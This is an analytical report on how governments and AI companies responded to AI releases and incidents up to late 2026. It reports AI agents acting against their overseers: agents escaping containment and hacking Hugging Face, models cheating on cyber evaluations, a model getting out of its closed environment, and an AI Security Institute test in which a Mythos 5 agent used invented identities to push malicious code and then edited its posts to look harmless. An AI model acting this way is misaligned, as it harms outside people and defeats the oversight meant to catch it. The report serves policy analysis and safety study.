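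The first American response was weak. Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, the White House was monitoring the situation (Revell, *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face*, 2026). In early August, politicians and activists from both left and right blamed the lack of action on Trump's ties to the industry (Reuters, *Trump’s tech ties come under fire after AI agents go rogue*, 2026). The administration finished its framework for testing models at about that time, but the June order had already set a deadline of 1 August, so the timing is not evidence of a reaction.

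Members of Congress were quicker to use the incident. Within about two weeks, a Democrat and a Republican had cited it when introducing a bill requiring developers to build "kill switches" into their models, according to FedScoop's *Public interest coalition urges Congress to investigate OpenAI, Hugging Face hack*. Another Republican cited it as a reason to give more resources to CAISI, the renamed American AI safety institute. On 9 September, Senator Hawley opened an investigation and gave OpenAI until 1 October to answer 16 questions. Senator Blumenthal also sent questions, according to CNA's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face hack by rogue AI agents*. Hawley and Blumenthal had also led the questioning of Altman in May 2023.

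Several larger measures became public in late September, but they cannot all be credited to the incident. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers. Axios reported that this investigation had begun before OpenAI disclosed the intrusion. On 25 September the United States announced a channel with China for discussing AI incidents, and four days later Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The content of both suggests that AI incidents influenced them, but by then there had been several, and the heads of two leading AI companies had publicly called for the industry to pace itself.

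The American response to the break-in looks odd beside the treatment of Fable 5. The Commerce Department issued a binding order in three days after someone found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards, though by Anthropic's account this had harmed nobody. The break-in led to letters, proposed laws and a voluntary agreement. Existing legal powers may explain the difference more simply than political donations do. Like Italy's privacy regulator, the department acted where it already had the power. Export law let it control who could use a model, but no federal law gave it similar power over how a company tests one. Critics would point to the $25 million that, according to Reuters, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave in 2025 to a political committee aligned with Trump.

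### The triggers compared

The table uses the first notable step by a national government or legislature and leaves out statements that officials were monitoring a situation.

| Trigger | Time to first official action | Was it binding? | Who learned what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public release: ChatGPT, November 2022 | 120 days, to Italy's ban | Yes | Anyone who tried it, what it could and could not do |
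| Public release: Fable 5, June 2026 | 3 days, to US export controls | Yes | Users, what it could do; officials, that someone had got around a safeguard |
| Private demonstration: Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Same day, to the Treasury's meeting with banks | No | Selected organisations, where their software was weak; everyone else, what Anthropic published |
| Published warning: extinction statement, May 2023 | About a week, to the announcement of the British summit | No | Readers, that experts were worried |
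| Incident: Hugging Face, disclosed July 2026 | About two weeks, to a bill in Congress | No | OpenAI and a few outside researchers, how the agents behaved; the public, a partly redacted account |

Both binding actions followed public releases, but two cases are too few to establish a rule. The table also leaves out releases and warnings that governments ignored, and including them would make every trigger look less effective. Its starting points are also not comparable, because officials knew about Mythos before the announcement, while hardly anyone in government expected ChatGPT.

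People also learn different things from different triggers. A demonstration of hacking works because banks and cybersecurity agencies already know what a break-in is and what to do about one. Giving selected companies a few weeks of access would probably not have revealed that some people become dependent on a flattering chatbot. The Mythos case does not show that a private demonstration can replace real use in revealing harms of that kind.

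### Had three years of chatbots prepared the officials?

Defenders of early release can argue that the comparison is unfair, and that officials understood the 2026 warnings only because they had spent three years with public chatbots. If Anthropic had shown a finance minister a model like Mythos in 2022, the minister might have thought the company was exaggerating to make a sale.

This argument has some merit. Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, said that Mythos "reminds us how fast the AI world moves", which suggests he saw it as the latest in a series of advances. Governments had also founded the British and American institutes in the year after ChatGPT's release, so neither existed to see a private demonstration in 2022. Anthropic said it had worked with American government testers for nearly two years before the June order.

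On the other hand, most of the people who reacted fastest were responsible for banks and computer security, and they had worried about software flaws long before ChatGPT. They didn't need experience with chatbots to understand that someone could find weaknesses in a bank's systems more cheaply. Familiarity with chatbots probably made them more willing to believe the claim, but the repaired flaws would have been persuasive evidence without it.

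Even if the objection is right, it shows only that officials needed experience with some public chatbot, not that they needed it as early as November 2022. They had about 40 months between ChatGPT's release and the announcement of Mythos. If OpenAI had waited six months, they would have had 34, and they would very likely still have understood the warning. The objection also gives little reason to release every later model. Once officials know enough to take a demonstration seriously, they learn less from another public release, while a more capable model puts more people at risk.

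### The problem of secrecy

The stronger argument against holding models back is that a company can still use them internally. Anthropic used an early version of Mythos from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the announcement, according to *Claude Mythos Preview*, a summary of the system card. The public did not know about that use and had no say in it.

According to Hawley's letter, OpenAI's internal model was involved in 95% of the agents' attack activity, so most of the damage came from a model that the public could not use. Withholding it from customers did not protect Hugging Face. This somewhat supports Altman's warning against building powerful AI in a basement, although OpenAI itself had kept this model internal.

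Outside scrutiny after the event was limited. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, which also studies AI safety, spent six days at OpenAI. MeriTalk reported that they could not question the internal model and that OpenAI redacted details about it. They mostly examined one week in July, although agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May. In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight*, Branch (2026) objected that developers largely decide for themselves how to test their models and what to disclose.

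Executive Order 14409 does little about this. Developers may ask the government to assess a model that is still in development, but the early access period counts back from the date they plan to give the model to other partners. A company that keeps a model for its own use has no such date and never has to take part.

Release is a drastic remedy for secrecy because it gives the model to attackers along with everyone else. A government could instead require companies to report their most capable internal models and let inspectors test them. A company can also publish a detailed account of a model without selling it, as Anthropic did in its system card. But Anthropic wrote that account itself and chose when to publish it, and readers could not test the model to find out what the account had left out.

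## What the new rules and institutes could do by 2026

People who could not test Mythos themselves had to trust Anthropic's account or that of an outside body with access to the model. The British and American governments founded their safety institutes in 2023 partly to be such bodies, and EU legislators wrote their rules on general-purpose models partly so that officials could check developers' claims. Whether the institutes and rules helped in 2026 depends on how much of them remained by then and on what the surviving institutions could do.

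### What survived after January 2025

The United States changed course most abruptly. President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025, which ended its requirement to report very large training runs. NIST's voluntary framework for managing AI risks remained in place, but *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) reports that the administration's AI Action Plan recommended removing the framework's references to misinformation, diversity and climate change.

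International meetings shifted their focus from AI's dangers to its opportunities. The Seoul summit in May 2024, the first after Bletchley, was still mainly about safety. At the next one, in Paris in February 2025, governments and companies mostly discussed economic benefits and announced investments of more than $100 billion. The United States and Britain refused to sign the closing statement, and Vice President JD Vance criticised "hand-wringing about safety". India called its February 2026 summit the AI Impact Summit. The G7 produced a code of conduct on AI risks in 2023, but its 2025 statement on AI did not contain the word "safety", according to Kraus.

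The EU kept its rules for general-purpose models but postponed those for high-risk AI. It moved the start date for uses such as hiring from August 2026 to December 2027, and for AI built into regulated products from August 2027 to August 2028.

| Measure | Fate by November 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | Ended | Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| American institute | Weakened | Two new names, no permanent head, no recent public reports |
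| British institute | Changed | New name and narrower remit, later more money |
| AI summits | Changed | The focus moved from safety to economic opportunity |
| G7 Hiroshima process | Weakened | G7 leaders turned to adoption and growth |
| International network of institutes | Changed | It dropped "safety" from its name but kept meeting |
| EU duties for general-purpose models | Kept | The Commission gained powers to enforce them in August 2026 |
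| EU duties for high-risk uses | Weakened | Legislators postponed them by 12 to 16 months |
| China's interim measures | Kept | Regulators added rules on labelling AI content in 2025 |

The network of institutes now calls itself the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, but the new name is weak evidence that its work has changed. The institutes' activities are a better guide to their capacity. In July 2025 members published a joint exercise on how to test AI agents for fraud, leaks of sensitive information and cyberattack, and they met again in Seoul a year later.

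### The British institute's staff, access and tests

The British government renamed its institute the AI Security Institute shortly after the Paris summit. The institute also said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, although in 2023 it had promised to study bias and misinformation. The new remit was narrower but still allowed work beyond weapons and hacking. The institute's *Updates on AISI's work*, a dated list of its publications, includes later work on persuasion, flattery by chatbots and AI-generated images of child abuse.

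The AI Security Institute grew quickly at first. By May 2024, six months after its founding, it had more than 30 technical researchers and was opening an office in San Francisco to be near the developers. Its annual budget is now about eight times the $10 million its American counterpart gets.

The institute's access to models took longer to develop. It said in February 2024 that it had begun testing models before release, but Bernardi and colleagues reported that May that it had still not received frontier models in time. The earliest pre-release test of a named model that it lists is of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It published that test with the American institute in November 2024. By late 2025 it had studied more than 30 systems.

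The institute still relies on voluntary agreements with the main developers, according to Country News' *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new breaches*, so a developer that disliked its findings could stop cooperating. But these agreements have given it unusually deep access, since developers let it switch off some of the filters that block dangerous requests. It can then measure what a model can do as well as what the public version will do.

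The UK AI Security Institute found ways around the safeguards of every system it tested, but the effort this took varied a lot. For some kinds of harmful request, its experts needed 40 times as much effort to break one model's safeguards as they had needed for another released six months earlier. The institute shares such weaknesses with developers, who can repair them before release. This probably makes released models somewhat safer, though some of the improvement comes from developers' own testing.

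In mid-2026 the institute also estimated that leading open models were 4 to 7 months behind the best closed ones at cyber tasks, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Anyone can download open models and run them without the developer's safeguards, so if a developer withholds a dangerous ability from the public, defenders may have only about half a year before others can get something similar. An institute therefore needs to test quickly for its warnings to be of much use.

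### When the institute's own tests went wrong

In the summer of 2026, the AI Security Institute was the source of an incident. Its *Incident Report* (2026) describes a comparison of two cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks where an AI agent tries to complete an attack. The institute tested seven models on the task, with 122 runs in total. It gave the agents access to the real internet so they could download tools, and it turned off the developers' cyber filters.

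In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unrequested actions against real people and organisations. In the worst case, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to put malicious code into an open-source project that people use. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities, and used those identities to press one maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and the institute found no evidence that anyone was harmed.

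The behaviour was concentrated in one model:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

These shares are poor estimates of how often the models would do this elsewhere. The runs were not independent, because one agent left public messages offering to collaborate, and later agents found and reused the accounts it had set up. The public versions of the models also have their filters on. In some runs, staff had set up the task wrongly, so the agent believed it could succeed only by going beyond the task. But some agents misbehaved even when they had all they needed to solve the task as intended. The institute could not say how far the agents believed they were in a fictional test.

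The incident gives mixed evidence about the institute's competence. Its security team noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from, and staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert. About a week later, the institute published a detailed account of its mistakes. But the agents had been active since 25 July, and the alert came on 28 July. It came from general security software because the institute had no system to monitor the test as it ran.

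The institute also had some warning. In April it had reported that an agent in one of its closed test environments had worked out the institute's name and a staff member's identity. On 21 July, four days before the trouble began, it reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber evaluations. Both reports gave it reason to restrict what agents could reach, though neither described an attack on outsiders. The institute admitted that it had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models and had not reconsidered soon enough as models improved.

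The AI Security Institute paused its riskiest cyber tests. By 1 October it was able to resume most of its evaluations, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had helped it tighten internet access, monitor agents live and redesign the tests. The institute had also shown that it could study the same behaviour more safely. In an entirely simulated test that it published on 28 September, GPT-6 Astra carried out unrequested attacks of this kind more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

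### What British officials did with the findings

Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, told The Indian Express within days that finding and sharing new behaviour like this was what the government had set the institute up to do. That is a convenient way to describe a failure of containment, though it is also true. Several more concrete steps followed that autumn:

- In September the government made Jade Leung, who had joined the institute in October 2023, its vice-chair and security adviser to a new AI Taskforce, as the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced.
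- In October it promised the institute another £120 million, according to AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.
- The same budget included £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate and respond to incidents with rogue agents, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026).

The institute cannot take all the credit for this money. OpenAI and Anthropic had also disclosed incidents, and less than a week before the budget, governments and companies around the world had taken websites offline after AI models found critical flaws in the programming language PHP. The new unit closely matches the institute's findings, but it could equally have been a response to the break-in at Hugging Face.

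The institute's influence is easier to trace at the end of November, when its directors wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham (de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*), and he quoted the letter to a parliamentary committee the next day. The directors stressed that they were highly uncertain, but believed that AI's abilities could grow faster than people's ability to control them. They also wrote that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

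Burnham said he would use Britain's presidency of the G20, the group of the largest economies, to seek an agreement on human control, transparency, independent oversight and keeping AI from "bad actors". WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* reports that he hoped leaders would sign it in November 2027. He conceded that the world could not wait that long to act. The institute could get the head of government to repeat its warning, including the uncertainty, but Britain had still not turned the institute's findings into duties for developers.

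### The American institute

The American institute had much the same job as the British one and began in the same month, but by late 2026 it was in far worse condition. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025 and also tasked it with guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. In 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

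CAISI's leadership kept changing. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and the head of NIST took over temporarily (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). CAISI still had no permanent director in November.

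The institute also stopped publishing its assessments of AI systems, and in August members of Congress began to ask why. It may still have been testing them. In July, it and the British institute assessed the cyber abilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and the British institute published the result. The American institute also has a role in the administration's framework for testing models before release, and some of that work may be secret. But schools, companies and other governments can't act on unpublished findings, and outsiders can't judge how good the tests are.

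In October the administration planned to move three of the institute's senior officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, which relayed a report by The Information. An official said the move was needed because of poor coordination with the Commerce Department. By November the institute's staff were informally reporting to a White House office, two former officials told the Associated Press. Critics feared that political appointees would soften findings that embarrassed the industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the institute more influence and money. Both could happen, since an adviser may gain influence by becoming less independent.

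OpenAI asked for more money for the institute, and in June a House of Representatives committee approved a bill that would establish it in law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Despite Leicht's warning, the institute lasted nearly two years longer than Biden's order, but because no law established it, its mission and management still changed with the administration's priorities.

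Money and a director would not solve every problem. Sayash Kapoor told the Associated Press that there was still no standard way to test how safely agents act in the real world. A tester who checks only that an agent booked the right flight will miss any serious mistake it made on the way. Someone has to examine every step, which takes far more work than marking a chatbot's answers.

### The EU's AI Office

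The European Commission has the strongest legal powers of the three but the shortest record of using them. It could enforce the duties for general-purpose models only from 2 August 2026, a year after those duties took effect. Through its AI Office, it can now demand documents, test a model itself, and order a provider to reduce a serious risk or withdraw the model. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Most leading developers have signed a voluntary code that explains how to comply, but Meta refused.

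The delay mattered in the spring of 2026, when the Commission spent weeks asking for access to Mythos and could not yet compel a developer to provide it. It might not be able to do so now in a similar case. The Act covers models that a company places on the EU market, so it may not cover a model that a developer uses only internally, and its coverage of one shown only to selected partners abroad is doubtful. Officials most need a right of access in these cases, because they cannot buy a subscription and test the model themselves.

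By the end of November the AI Office had held its new powers for less than four months, too short a time to judge whether it can run a difficult investigation against a large company. The EU's rules have already survived a long change in political mood, because repealing or amending an EU law takes a majority in the Parliament and among the member states, whereas a president was able to revoke the American rule with a signature.

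### State laws

The American reporting rule's threshold survived in state law. SB 53, which California enacted eight months after Trump revoked Biden's order, uses the order's threshold of 10²⁶ operations, as SB 1047 had. Even if officials chose the number roughly, it gave state legislators a definition that developers already knew.

After Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he asked a group of academics how California should regulate frontier models. They reported in June 2025 and recommended transparency and incident reporting, and Senator Scott Wiener rewrote SB 53 to follow their advice. Many of the largest developers had already promised at the Seoul summit to publish the kind of safety plans SB 53 requires. A voluntary promise from the early wave therefore became law, although it took more than a year and SB 53 asks for much less than SB 1047 would have.

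New York's legislature passed a similar bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025, with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after its sponsors agreed to bring it closer to California's law. It takes effect in January 2027, so nobody can yet say how well it works.

Congress might have prevented all this in 2025, when it considered banning most state AI laws without passing a federal law to replace them. Jared Polis, the governor of Colorado, supported a ban even though he had signed one of the most important state laws a year earlier.

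### Retreat or foundation

Kraus interprets the events of 2025 as a general retreat from AI safety by liberal democracies. Besides the summits and the new names, he points out that the European Commission withdrew a proposed AI liability law, that Sweden's prime minister wanted to pause the AI Act, and that an agreement by leading companies to protect elections from AI expired and was not replaced. *Governing AI Decision‐Making* (Mark and Morison, 2025) describes a similar softening in the United States, the EU and China after 2024, though it is mainly about governments' own use of algorithms.

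This is a fair description of 2025, but fading attention does not explain it. Public concern and the number of witnesses at congressional hearings on AI both stayed well above their 2022 levels that year. Kraus offers better explanations, which are Trump's election, competition with China, lobbying, and growing evidence that AI was useful and profitable. Trump's election cannot explain France's earlier reversal, though. France proposed extending the AI Act to general-purpose models in 2022, but opposed binding rules for them in late 2023, after the French start-up Mistral had raised €105 million.

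If Kraus is right, ChatGPT's success contributed both to the new measures and to governments' later retreat from them, because it alarmed officials but also showed them an industry they didn't want to lose. Counting the rules that followed the release captures the effect of that alarm but not the later pressure to weaken them.

Both articles came out in 2025, before the incidents of 2026. The opposing view is that the early measures left governments with people, methods and laws they could use once the danger became more concrete. One test is whether officials in 2026 used something that would not have existed without the early wave.

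Early model releases clearly helped the British government adapt. The staff who tested Mythos, found the misbehaving agents and briefed the prime minister worked for an institute founded in 2023. A government could not have created it within a few weeks of Mythos appearing. The institute's earliest listed test of a named model before release came a year after its founding, so at that pace an institute founded in April 2026 would have published its first such test in the spring of 2027. The EU's powers and the laws in California and New York also rest on work from 2023 and 2024.

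The American federal response fits this view much less well. Trump's June order gave the decisive cyber tests to the National Security Agency, and the Commerce Department used export controls against Fable 5. Both the agency and export controls existed long before ChatGPT. The American institute had worked with Anthropic for nearly two years, which probably helped officials understand what they were dealing with, but they could have acted without that work.

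The early releases may explain why Britain and the United States both set up institutes, but they cannot explain why the institutes later diverged. The two governments reacted to the same chatbots, announced their institutes in the same week and gave them similar tasks. Three years later, the British institute could get a warning to the prime minister, while the American one had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research. This difference came from what each government chose to do afterwards.

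## What OpenAI's leaders and staff said about their reasons

Several people involved in OpenAI's decision to release ChatGPT have described the reasons for it. Those reasons affect how far to trust OpenAI's promise to change course if releasing models became too risky. If it launched ChatGPT mainly to keep ahead of rivals, it had less reason to stop when launches no longer helped society. OpenAI's motives cannot settle whether the release helped society adjust, because it could have helped even if OpenAI did not intend it to.

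This testimony has obvious weaknesses. Most of it comes from people with money or a reputation at stake, and some of them were remembering events from years earlier.

### Why OpenAI launched ChatGPT

Roose (2023) reports in *How ChatGPT kicked off an AI arms race* that in mid-November 2022 an executive told OpenAI's staff to release a free chatbot within two weeks. The order confused some staff because the company had spent the year working towards GPT-4. Willison (2025) quotes a Forbes report that Altman and his colleagues had shelved the chatbot that autumn to focus on tools for particular fields. According to the report, they changed their minds after those tools failed to catch on inside the company and image generators such as Stable Diffusion set off a boom.

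Greg Brockman gave a more practical reason in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* (September 2026). GPT-4 had finished training in about August 2022, and he was sure it would change the world. He saw ChatGPT as a way to test the computer systems GPT-4 would need once it had many users. He did not expect people to love the older model behind ChatGPT, and OpenAI had been paying about 200 testers to use the chatbot.

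MIT Technology Review's *ChatGPT is everywhere. Here's where it came from* (2023) reports that, the day before the launch, OpenAI presented ChatGPT to a journalist as a small update to InstructGPT, an earlier model. Altman called it an early demo and "very much a research release". The launch was so quiet that some of the company's safety staff did not notice it, according to the report that Willison quoted in 2023.

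Competition was probably a reason too, since OpenAI's staff had heard rumours of an Anthropic chatbot. Reuters' *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026) suggests that the AI boom might have come later without the rivalry between the two companies.

These motives are compatible, because a company can want to test its servers and also beat a competitor. But none of these accounts mentions giving society time to adjust. That motive is also unlikely, because employees guessed that at most 100,000 people would try ChatGPT in its first week, too few for them to expect the release to alert legislators around the world.

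Altman came closer to the argument soon after the launch. The Decoder reports that he said it was impossible to get AI right without contact with reality, and that OpenAI would "try to make our mistakes while the stakes are low". He was talking about OpenAI learning from its own mistakes. The company extended the idea to society in February 2023, after ChatGPT had become a success. The argument could have influenced the release of GPT-4 the following month, especially since Brockman had expected that model to be important, but by then OpenAI also had a popular product to improve.

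### What the board knew

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, said in 2024 that the directors "learned about ChatGPT on Twitter", according to Fortune. In testimony for Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which went to trial in 2026, she said that an employee had asked another director whether the board knew about the new product, and that she then saw screenshots of it online, according to tportal's *Altman?*. Shivon Zilis, another former director, testified that the board had "voiced extreme concern" about the lack of communication, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026).

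Neither witness was neutral. Toner had voted to remove Altman in 2023. Zilis works for Musk's company Neuralink and is the mother of four of his children, and Musk owns a competitor of OpenAI. Still, their accounts agree, and only Zilis had close ties to Musk. Musk's lawyer also attacked Altman's honesty. When asked whether he always told the truth, Altman said there were surely times he had not, according to KIOS's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026). Most people would have to say the same, so the answer reveals little about his honesty.

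The jury rejected Musk's claims (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). But the case was about whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose, so the verdict does not show what the board knew about ChatGPT.

Directors can object to learning about a launch on Twitter without thinking the product is dangerous. If OpenAI considered ChatGPT a minor update, it may have seen no need to consult them. But a company that meant a launch to prepare society for advanced AI would probably have told its board first, so the testimony counts against that motive. OpenAI may, however, have regarded gradual release as a standing policy that it didn't need to justify again for each launch.

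### The lesson of GPT-2

That policy began with GPT-2, a language model OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news, so it withheld the strongest version and released successively larger ones over the rest of the year. The Decoder says OpenAI apparently continued the releases because the harm did not appear and competitors were offering similar models anyway.

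One lesson of GPT-2 is that people are bad at predicting harm from a model they have not released. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* takes this view, saying that the company learns from iterative deployment as well as from theory because theory alone cannot predict every problem. Another possible lesson is that the caution had few drawbacks and gave researchers several months to look for misuse before the strongest version came out. The lack of harm fits both lessons, since a weak model might have done little damage however OpenAI released it.

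ChatGPT's launch kept the idea of learning from use but dropped the pauses between steps, which had given outsiders time to study GPT-2.

The approach also assumes that each model is a good guide to the next. The blogger Zvi argues in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* that AI has already made several sudden jumps and that models' behaviour could change abruptly as they become more capable. If so, a series of harmless releases would be weak evidence that the next one would also be harmless.

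### From smaller steps to slower development

In Stanford eCorner's *Responsible AI Deployment* (2024), Altman said that as models became more capable, OpenAI would have to deploy them "even more iteratively" instead of releasing a major model every couple of years, but he admitted that it was not obvious how to do so.

In December 2025, Altman told a television audience that no other technology had spread so fast and that the "rate of change" concerned him, according to *Even the man behind ChatGPT, OpenAI CEO Sam Altman, is worried* (Fore, 2025). A week earlier, he had reportedly declared a code red over Google and told his staff to improve ChatGPT faster. In April 2026, he wrote in *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) that he expected periods when developers would have to solve problems before going any further.

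In July, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, Altman went further and said on a podcast that developers might have to pace AI development to give "enough time for society to harden" around new capabilities. NDTV described this as the first time he had acknowledged such a need. In May 2023, OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* had already suggested limiting how much the most advanced AI could improve each year, but Altman now treated slower development as something the industry might soon need.

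At around the same time, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It urged the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for managing the pace of AI. The aim was to make a slowdown possible, and the statement did not ask companies to slow down immediately. OpenAI replied that the world might need to pace AI "at some point in the future".

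OpenAI's position changed within two months. In September Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling on the industry to slow down enough for safety work to keep up. Altman wrote that he agreed, according to ANI's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman*. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026) reports that he accepted slowing down would have a downside. In another post that month, he warned that humans could lose control of the future to AI, or that one person or company could gain too much power.

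He also said in Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026) that OpenAI should not train or deploy a model without a credible case that people could control it, and called this a conversation "the world is overdue for". The remark is awkward because he had defended early release partly as a way to start the conversation. After nearly four years of public chatbots, he evidently thought that people had still not properly discussed how to control much stronger systems.

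### OpenAI's proposed limits

On 30 November 2026, the fourth anniversary of ChatGPT's release, Altman and Brockman published an essay called *People must remain in control of the future*. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), the essay proposed that society limit how much smarter than people a superintelligence may become, and relax the limit as safety methods and human abilities improve. It also proposed requiring developers to show that they have adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. OpenAI thought the first threshold should depend mainly on whether people can still monitor the models.

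The essay suggests basing thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln *p*)

Here *p* is the probability that the model gave to each word (or piece of a word) that actually came next. If *p* is always 1/10, the perplexity is 10, as though the model were choosing among ten equally likely words. If *p* is always 1/5, the perplexity is 5. Better models therefore have lower perplexity.

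A compute threshold can miss a model that reaches the same ability with less computation. Perplexity avoids this weakness because it measures the trained model itself. But it depends on the test text, and it does not measure whether a model can carry out a cyberattack. A developer can also train a model to reason or use tools much better without making it much better at predicting ordinary text. OpenAI recognised that perplexity is not enough and proposed using it alongside other tests.

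### What early release can and cannot change

Releasing a model early shortens the time between building it and showing it to the public, while slower development lengthens the time between building one model and the next.

Suppose a developer finishes a new model every 12 months and releases it to the public 6 months later. If the developer starts releasing each model immediately, people see each one 6 months sooner, but they still have only 12 months between models. If development then speeds up to one model every 4 months, they have a third as long to adjust to each. The developer has no release delay left to remove, so it would have to build more slowly to give people more time.

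Early release can therefore give people extra notice of a model only for as long as the developer would otherwise have kept it secret. By Brockman's dates, OpenAI had GPT-4 for about seven months before releasing it. An immediate release would have given people at most seven months' more notice, and OpenAI would have lost the time it spent making the model safer. Early release looks much more valuable in Altman's example of building GPT-7 in secret because the secrecy in that example lasts for years.

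OpenAI recognised in February 2023 that a company can both release models early and slow down. But Altman later called for a slower pace so that society could "harden", which implies that release alone had not given it enough time to adapt.

Defenders of the 2023 policy can reply that it worked for the chatbots of the time, and that AI development then sped up for other reasons. Some evidence supports this. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports an estimate by METR that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because AI was helping with the work. This makes the decision to release ChatGPT easier to defend, but it does less to support OpenAI's hope that gradual releases would make the whole transition gradual.

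### How much the companies slowed down

Amodei published a second essay on the same day as OpenAI's. He still thought stopping AI development was neither feasible nor desirable, but wanted to slow it. Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. It would also wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to help make future models more capable, according to Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving*. Amodei wanted Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

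A six-week delay is small if development has doubled in speed. Even if Anthropic had made no progress during those weeks, it could do in the other 46 weeks of the year what would previously have taken it 92. Some of its work did continue, and staff used the delay to find and fix over 18,000 security problems, which may have been worth more than the time lost.

In 2023 OpenAI promised to change its plans if the harms of deployment, including an unsafe race, came to outweigh the benefits. A commercial race had begun by early that year, and the company kept releasing models. It made larger changes in August and September 2026, when it paused training to work on safety and security. The September pause followed an incident in which a model got out of its closed environment and reached the internet, according to *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026).

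OpenAI changed its plans mainly because of dangers that appeared while it was training and testing models. Its 2023 condition was about deployment, and holding back products would not have prevented these incidents. The company never said publicly how it weighed the race against the benefits of release, so outsiders cannot tell whether it had applied the condition before 2026.

OpenAI still supports wide release. Altman said in August 2026 that "society and the model will evolve together", according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026). OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* argues that the future is safer if many people share the power that AI brings. This is a reason to give many people access to AI, but not to do so early, since a company could release a model two years late and still offer it to everyone.

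### Learning or self-interest

The change in OpenAI's position could be a reasonable response to evidence. Its models had become much more capable and had attacked another company, and Altman had said in 2024 that iterative deployment might one day become a worse strategy. Amodei, who had made the opposite choice in 2022 by holding Claude back, had reached a similar view. He told TIME's *Inside Anthropic* that holding it back was probably right but "not totally clear-cut". New evidence is a plausible explanation for why they later agreed about slowing down after disagreeing about releasing a chatbot.

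They also both run leading AI companies, so the suspicion of regulatory capture that Altman's proposals raised in 2023 applies here too. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, made this charge against Amodei's proposals and complained that Amodei had not explained who would control the regulators.

Whether a limit protects the leading companies depends on its design. Expensive paperwork would deter new companies. A cap on capability would help rivals at first, because the leader would have to stop while they caught up. A limit on the speed of improvement would tend to keep companies in the same order. OpenAI's proposal is too vague to tell which effect would be largest.

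OpenAI might also want common limits because it fears losing its lead. Google released four frontier models between mid-October and late November 2026, while OpenAI said its September pause had a "real competitive cost". Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’* quotes OpenAI's argument that shared standards would protect more cautious companies from a disadvantage. Careful companies do face this problem, but a company that only wanted its rivals to slow down could make the same argument.

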